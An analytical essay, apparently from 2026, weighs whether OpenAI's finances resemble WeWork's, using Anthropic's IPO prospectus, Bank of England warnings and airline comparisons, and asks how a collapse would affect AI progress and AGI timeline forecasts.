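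Marcus thinks OpenAI's fall would spread further. According to a short summary of his argument, 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI：AI时代最大的“WeWork”？*, he expects that a serious setback at OpenAI could cause a panic that reaches Nvidia and the big cloud companies. This is plausible because OpenAI's suppliers are building on the assumption that it will pay for the compute it has ordered. If it stopped paying, they would lose revenue they had counted on, and their shareholders would start to worry that other customers might stop paying too.

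How far the damage spread would depend on why OpenAI had failed. If it had lost its customers to Anthropic and Google, those companies would need more compute to serve them. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic has at times wanted more compute than the cloud providers would supply, so it might take over some of OpenAI's capacity. If customers had instead decided that AI in general wasn't worth the price, nobody would want the capacity, and that would be a bubble bursting. Even in the first case, a panic among lenders could make it hard for a healthy rival to pay for OpenAI's unused data centres.

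The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 26, 2026) offers the best support for Marcus's worry. The Bank described the financing of AI as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and judged that stress in one part of the financial system had become more likely to spread to another. Financing is circular when money returns to where it came from, as when a supplier invests in a company that then buys from it. Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI is like this.

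The Bank of England estimates that the largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year, more than double last year's amount (Dow Jones, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026). It estimates that their debts and off-balance-sheet commitments, such as leases and guarantees not recorded as debt, exceed $4 trillion. The Bank warned that these commitments could come under strain if expectations of AI revenue fell.

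In the week of November 16, the companies in the Nasdaq Composite index lost more than $4 trillion in market value, over three times OpenAI's valuation. Prices partly recovered, and the Bank found that spillovers to other markets were limited. This is mildly reassuring, but the Bank is more worried about a failure to repay debts, which is harder to absorb than a fall in share prices. Its warning is a good reason to think that a collapse in AI spending would do wide damage, but a much weaker reason to think that OpenAI's failure alone would cause such a collapse.

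### Anthropic opens its books

Anthropic published its prospectus on October 26, 2026, the first full public disclosure by a company founded as a frontier lab. It gave investors a chance to find out whether AI labs in general had finances like WeWork's.

Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, nearly five dollars for every dollar of revenue. Almost none of that loss came from running the business. Most of it, $72.4 billion, was a non-cash charge of the kind that increased OpenAI's net loss for 2025. The charge arose because Anthropic had borrowed through convertible notes, loans that the lender can exchange for shares, and its rising valuation made those shares worth more. Franzen identifies another $8.72 billion of non-cash charges on other financial instruments, and together these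 charges slightly exceed the net loss.

Anthropic's operating loss for the half-year was $693 million, or about four cents per dollar of revenue. It made an operating profit in the second quarter but lost $567 million in the third, on revenue of $17 billion. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the company's explanation from its amended prospectus of November 2. The company said it had spent $5 billion on compute under short-term contracts, which cost much more than long-term ones, and had taken a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. Without the donation charge, it would have made a third-quarter operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The compute spending is harder to exclude, because Anthropic needed it to serve its customers.

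The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that Anthropic was profitable, citing $3.9 billion of positive cash flow in the first half and the $131 billion it still held of the $141 billion it had raised. "Profitable" is a little generous, because the timing of payments made the cash flow look better and Anthropic told investors to expect further losses. Still, Anthropic has used only about $10 billion of its investors' money, which puts it in a very different position from WeWork.

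Anthropic does share WeWork's mismatch between fixed bills and customers who can leave. It has signed commitments worth $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. According to 吕 (2026), in *Anthropic更新招股书*, about half of that falls due by the end of 2030, and $69.8 billion within twelve months. That last sum is slightly more than Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate, so the company has to keep growing or draw on its reserves. Meanwhile, 80% of its first-half revenue came from customers who pay by usage.

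About $213.8 billion of the commitments still have conditions to meet or can be ended before they take effect. But Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, examined seven of the contracts, together worth $630 billion. He found that Anthropic cannot cancel about 70% of that amount and owes it whether or not it uses the capacity.

Before they bought, investors could read all of this, as well as the disclosure in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that a company owned by the seven founders would hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters. They still bought, at the stage where WeWork's IPO had failed. On November 19, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share in the largest IPO in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

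The shares opened at $111.50 and reached $114.99, but fell to around $86 the next day. On November 24 they closed at $81.91, below the IPO price, after falling as low as $75.61, according to *Anthropic Shares Sink Below $83 IPO Price* (Faisal, 2026). Reports that the company's value went from over $2 trillion to under $1 trillion exaggerate the fall, because the higher figure includes shares that Anthropic has yet to issue and the lower one does not. The share price fell by about a third from its highest point to its lowest. Buyers on the first morning did badly, but anyone who paid the IPO price had lost only about 1% by the close on November 24.

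Anthropic's IPO counts against the view that a frontier lab's valuation can't survive the publication of its accounts. Marcus had extended that view to Anthropic in October. But a few days of trading can't show whether there is a bubble, since investors in a bubble buy new shares eagerly, as they did in the dot-com boom.

Anthropic has shown that a frontier lab can come close to breaking even while growing fast, so nothing about the business itself forces OpenAI to lose money. But that also makes it harder for OpenAI to present its losses as a normal cost of building frontier models, since it lost $1.35 per dollar of revenue in the third quarter and Anthropic lost about three cents. Readers still can't learn what is in OpenAI's contracts from Anthropic's prospectus.

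### Airlines instead of offices

In June 2026 Marcus suggested in the Financial Times that AI companies might instead come to resemble airlines, "hobbled by small margins, intense competition, high expenses", and reliant on hardware that others make (quoted in Ma 2026, *Hyperscalers could end up resembling airlines*). He argues that the companies are all building more or less the same product, so they have to compete on price while paying for ever larger data centres. He also expects today's chips to lose their value quickly, unlike the railway tracks that outlasted the companies that built them.

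The airline comparison is a better guide to the AI sector than WeWork because it concerns a whole industry and allows for a product that people want. Air travel has grown enormously even though airlines have often been poor investments. United, Delta and American all went through Chapter 11 bankruptcy between 2002 and 2013, and all three still fly. An empty seat also resembles compute that a lab has to pay for but can't use.

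There is some evidence of pressure on prices. Ma notes that Microsoft was considering the Chinese model DeepSeek as a cheaper option for one of its AI agents. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. Anthropic's operating margin, excluding share-based pay and donations, fell from 19% to 15%, although Nolan attributes that mainly to expensive short-term compute.

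But a 15% margin would be excellent for an airline, and $600 million is small compared with the $5.4 billion growth in Anthropic's revenue that quarter. The companies' products also differ from each other more than airline seats do. OpenAI's revenue jumped when it released better models this year, whereas an airline that buys a new aircraft rarely gains much of a lead over rivals. The airline comparison will fit much better if the best models stop being noticeably better than cheap ones.

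Profit margins as thin as an airline's would also be bad for shareholders, even if no company went bankrupt. If OpenAI reached its forecast revenue of $105 billion in 2027 and kept 4% of it as profit, a plausible margin for an airline in an ordinary year, it would earn $4.2 billion. Its current valuation would be about 300 times that profit.

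## What would an OpenAI collapse mean for AI timelines?

AI timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach given levels of ability, such as AGI. If OpenAI collapsed, many people would conclude that AGI was further off than they had thought. The collapse could be evidence for that conclusion, by showing that the technology doesn't work well enough to pay for itself. It could also delay AGI by cutting off the money that buys compute. These two possibilities need separate treatment because a collapse could slow AI down without revealing anything wrong with the technology.

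### Marcus's argument from scaling

Marcus thinks the technical and financial problems are linked. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, 2025), he wrote that investors had put about half a trillion dollars into the idea that scaling, which means training larger models on more data with more compute, would produce AGI. But scaling was bringing smaller gains, and new models still made things up and failed at simple tasks. He concluded that AGI was not near and that many companies would probably never earn back their investment. That August he told Fortune that the "entire market" rested on people "imagining that scaling was going to solve all of this", as Lichtenberg (2025) reported in *‘It’s almost tragic’*. In *Things are so desperate at OpenAI*, Marcus asked what a bubble would mean for the valuations of OpenAI and Nvidia.

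The step from "no AGI" to "no return" is the weakest, because companies can earn a lot from models that fall well short of AGI. In the Fortune interview, Marcus roughly estimated the whole sector's revenue at $25 billion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. That revenue doesn't justify their valuations, but it shows that customers will pay for models that aren't AGI.

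AI companies could also fail to earn their valuations even if scaling works, because competition could keep prices low. Marcus wrote that the labs were in a price war because they all knew roughly the same recipe. Suppose a firm now pays someone $1,000 to do a job that a model can do with $10 of compute. A lab with no rivals could charge several hundred dollars for it. If five labs had equally good models, they would undercut each other until the price was not far above $10, and the firm would keep nearly all the savings. A better model that did a $10,000 job for the same $10 would save customers much more, but it would add little to the labs' profits if all five had one.

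The price of a given level of AI ability is falling fast. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The rate depends heavily on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an earlier estimate of 24.5-fold a year on one set of maths problems and 3.2-fold on a harder set.

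Falling prices are a sign of technical progress, because better methods and chips produce the same result with less compute. But if prices fell 13-fold over the next year, a lab that sold only today's abilities would have to sell 13 times as much to keep its revenue level. It might still make a profit on each sale, because its costs would fall too.

AI companies can escape competition by selling something better, but only until rivals copy it. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card lag the frontier by a year or less. It concluded that a company would struggle to keep a market advantage if its models stopped improving. OpenAI's surplus over the cost of serving customers grew in 2025, so competition hasn't taken all the gains so far. Still, companies are under pressure to keep paying for research, and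 would be even if every new model succeeded.

A collapse would be good evidence for Marcus's premise only if businesses had given up on AI because the models made too many mistakes, not if they had switched to one of OpenAI's rivals.

### Has progress slowed?

Existing evidence tests that premise more directly than a bankruptcy would. Some of it concerns loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. In a 2020 paper on scaling laws, which Marcus cites, OpenAI researchers found that each tenfold increase in compute reduces loss by about 11%. Everyone in the debate accepts diminishing returns of that kind, but Marcus made the stronger claim that scaling had stopped delivering large gains.

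On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). They cover pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little on this measure, although they came out almost three years apart. So Marcus was largely right about OpenAI's pretraining at the time. But the models improved a great deal in those years through later stages of training and longer reasoning before they answered. Marcus had expected the extra reasoning to help for a while, mainly in maths and coding, but not to rescue the industry.

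Pretraining progress then picked up again. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, and Mowshowitz read the data the same way.

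The new pace may not last. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argued in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. This is plausible, and it would make part of the acceleration a one-off. But it doesn't support Marcus's argument, because on this account OpenAI's stall came from engineering troubles and not from a limit to scaling. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape may be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI tested the models on only a small amount of text.

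Better prediction of text doesn't guarantee a more useful model. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 paper and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's falling loss curve on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) pointed out that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Marcus has objected since 2022 that predicting words is not the same as understanding them. The models' abilities are therefore better evidence than their loss.

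The most striking example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, produced the proof with the company's model Claude and released it on November 20. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several proof-checking programs.

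Marcus replied within two days. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), he called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that it meant AGI had arrived. He wrote that Alpöge had guided Claude for months, and that the two had relied on Lean and on a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics that people had built over years. He added that medicine and business have nothing similar. He compared the proof with the chess computer Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997, an astonishing feat that didn't generalise to much else. He also maintained that AI was still too unreliable for many uses and not profitable enough to justify the investment.

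He makes a good point about checking, because a model can improve quickly where a computer can check its answers, and most work can't be checked that way. He made this exception for maths and coding in early 2025, so the proof doesn't contradict what he said then. But coding is a far bigger market than pure mathematics. The comparison with Deep Blue is weak, because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude is a general-purpose model that businesses also use for programming and office work. AI also doesn't always need months of expert guidance. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a Quanta article on the 377 mathematical results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

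Marcus also quoted Sébastien Krier of Google DeepMind, who said that solving an old problem in pure maths "does not immediately widen Anthropic's operating margins". That is true, but it weakens the link Marcus drew in 2025. If a company can achieve a great technical success without becoming more profitable, then poor profits are weak evidence of whether the technology is succeeding.

The best recent evidence for Marcus's view comes from AI's performance on ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) examined the length of tasks, measured by the time a person would need, that AI can complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark were 33 times OpenAI's real figure and 41 times Google's. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on other measures but not on WeirdML, a programming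 test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. One explanation it offers is that recent training hasn't focused on such conditions.

A weaker version of the premise Marcus used against the valuations holds up. Benchmarks overstate what AI can do in messy, real work, and reliability is still a problem. But the claim that progress had stalled now looks wrong.

### How much would a loss of funding slow AI?

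A collapse could delay AGI even if the technology were working well. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* calls compute scaling "the key to AI progress", and compute costs money. A November 2026 estimate reported in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth in compute spending at about threefold a year for OpenAI and fourfold for Anthropic.

Suppose some level of ability requires ten times the training compute that labs use today. If compute grows by a factor of g each year, reaching that amount takes log 10 ÷ log g years.

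| Yearly growth in training compute (illustrative) | Years to a tenfold increase | Delay compared with threefold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 | none |
| 2-fold | 3.3 | 1.2 years |
| 1.5-fold | 5.7 | 3.6 years |

The delay shrinks if labs also find ways to do more with the same compute. Suppose each year better methods triple what a unit of compute can achieve. A tenfold increase in effective compute would then take about 1.0 years if hardware grows threefold a year and 1.5 years if it grows 1.5-fold, so the delay would be about six months instead of 3.6 years. The six-month estimate is probably too optimistic, since researchers need compute to test new methods and a shortage would also slow that research.

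The failure of OpenAI alone would delay AI progress much less than a general slowdown would. Suppose OpenAI had a quarter of all the compute used for training frontier models, and it vanished overnight. If the remaining compute kept tripling each year, the total would recover in about three months. If OpenAI had half, recovery would take seven or eight months.

If OpenAI collapsed, the data centres would still exist. Some would stand idle while creditors argued over them, but rivals could use the capacity. Anthropic has at times wanted more compute than it could get, and Google can pay for a great deal out of its own profits. OpenAI's staff would also find work quickly. When the board dismissed Altman in 2023, Microsoft offered to hire them all, and most threatened to leave. Customers could switch to Chinese models that anyone can download, so AI's existing abilities would remain available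 even if those models' developers fell behind.

One reason to expect a larger effect is that compute is becoming more concentrated. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (August 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the chip analyst Dylan Patel discussed how the two labs were on track to control most of the world's usable compute within a few years. If a company that size failed, it would leave a large gap. But they attributed this concentration to the labs earning more from compute than anyone else, which lets them outbid other buyers. If one of the labs dropped out, the remaining bidders would get more compute, probably at a lower price.

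A delay of years would require investors and lenders to pull back from the whole industry. That could happen, because total AI investment by the end of the decade was estimated in the same conversation at over $10 trillion, and the companies can't fund all of it from profits. OpenAI's failure might cause investors and lenders to pull back, but a weak economy or higher interest rates could too.

Searches of LessWrong, the EA Forum and Epoch AI's site found no forecast from 2025 or 2026 that models a funding crash. This is a serious gap because many forecasts depend heavily on compute. The closest is a comment on the LessWrong post *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, in which a commenter expected the growth in training compute to continue until 2026, when companies would finish data-centre sites that each draw a gigawatt of power. Such construction schedules suggest that a crash would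 slow the growth in compute only after a delay. Sites close to completion would probably still open, and the shortfall would come later, when unfunded projects were not built.

### What would be left after a crash?

Bret Taylor, the chairman of OpenAI's board, thinks AI is in a bubble and will transform the economy anyway. In *OpenAI board chair doubles down on CEO Sam Altman’s belief* (2025), Rogelberg reports that Taylor compares it with the dot-com boom. The Nasdaq fell 77% from its peak in March 2000, and companies such as Pets.com and Webvan failed. But Amazon survived, Google grew into one of the world's largest companies, and people who had expected the internet to change everything were, in Taylor's view, "kind of right". Global Crossing, a fibre-optic company once worth $55 billion, went bankrupt in 2002, as did many other companies that had laid fibre, but the buyers of their cables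 used them.

Taylor has an interest in reassuring people about OpenAI, but the history is sound, and it refutes the idea that a crash would prove AI useless. It is less helpful for predicting timelines. The internet could keep spreading after 2000 because companies had already laid more fibre than anyone needed. Frontier AI, however, has improved partly because labs spend much more on compute each year, so a crash could delay better models even if today's stayed in wide use.

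The writer Cory Doctorow had already challenged this kind of optimism in *What Kind of Bubble is AI?* (December 2023), arguing that some bubbles leave useful things behind and others leave almost nothing. WorldCom was a fraud, but it left fibre in the ground, whereas cryptocurrency left mostly "bad digital art and worse Austrian economics". He feared that large AI models would be closer to crypto. Even someone who bought a bankrupt lab's models and servers very cheaply would have to pay for the electricity, and he doubted that customers would pay enough to cover it. He thought that small models that run on ordinary hardware would survive, along with a lot of people with useful skills.

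Running costs are a small part of the total cost of an AI data centre. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion and its operating costs at $0.9 billion a year. If the owner spreads the up-front cost over five years, the total is $8.5 billion a year. Someone who bought the data centre out of bankruptcy for a tenth of the original price would pay under $1.7 billion a year, about a fifth as much. OpenAI's customers already pay more than enough to cover the servers' operating costs.

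Doctorow is on firmer ground about new models. He included the cost of training them among the bills that customers would have to cover, and OpenAI's customers don't yet cover it. Chips also wear out or become outdated much faster than fibre, so a buyer who waited several years for demand to return would have bought much less than the fibre companies' creditors did. (His record on such predictions is mixed. In the same article he expected Uber to go the way of WeWork, in the year Uber first made money from running its business.)

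### What do forecasters disagree about?

Forecasters already disagree widely about timelines, mainly for reasons other than OpenAI's finances. On November 13, 2026, Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he now expects superintelligence by 2030 and thinks it could come as early as 2027 (Patel, 2026). He defines superintelligence as AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field. Earlier in the year, he would have said it was at least most of a decade away. The speed of AI's progress in maths and other fields with checkable answers persuaded him that AI would soon match the best human AI researchers, and that automated research would then compress years of progress into one.

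In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel says it is "totally wrong" to assume that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. He says he has argued for a year and a half that the models are less useful because they learn poorly. He therefore agrees with sceptics about part of what limits AI's commercial value today, but he still expects superintelligence soon. He thinks AI needs to be good at AI research first, and that the rest will follow.

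In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His opponent, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, so he thinks it is as likely to come before then as after. They disagreed mainly about how likely an intelligence explosion is, and a bankruptcy at OpenAI would do little to settle that.

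A crash would still matter more to some of these forecasts than to others. If Patel is right, companies could develop superintelligence before OpenAI runs short of money, using data centres already paid for or under construction. Erdil's median leaves fourteen years, which is enough time for investors to lose confidence and later return.
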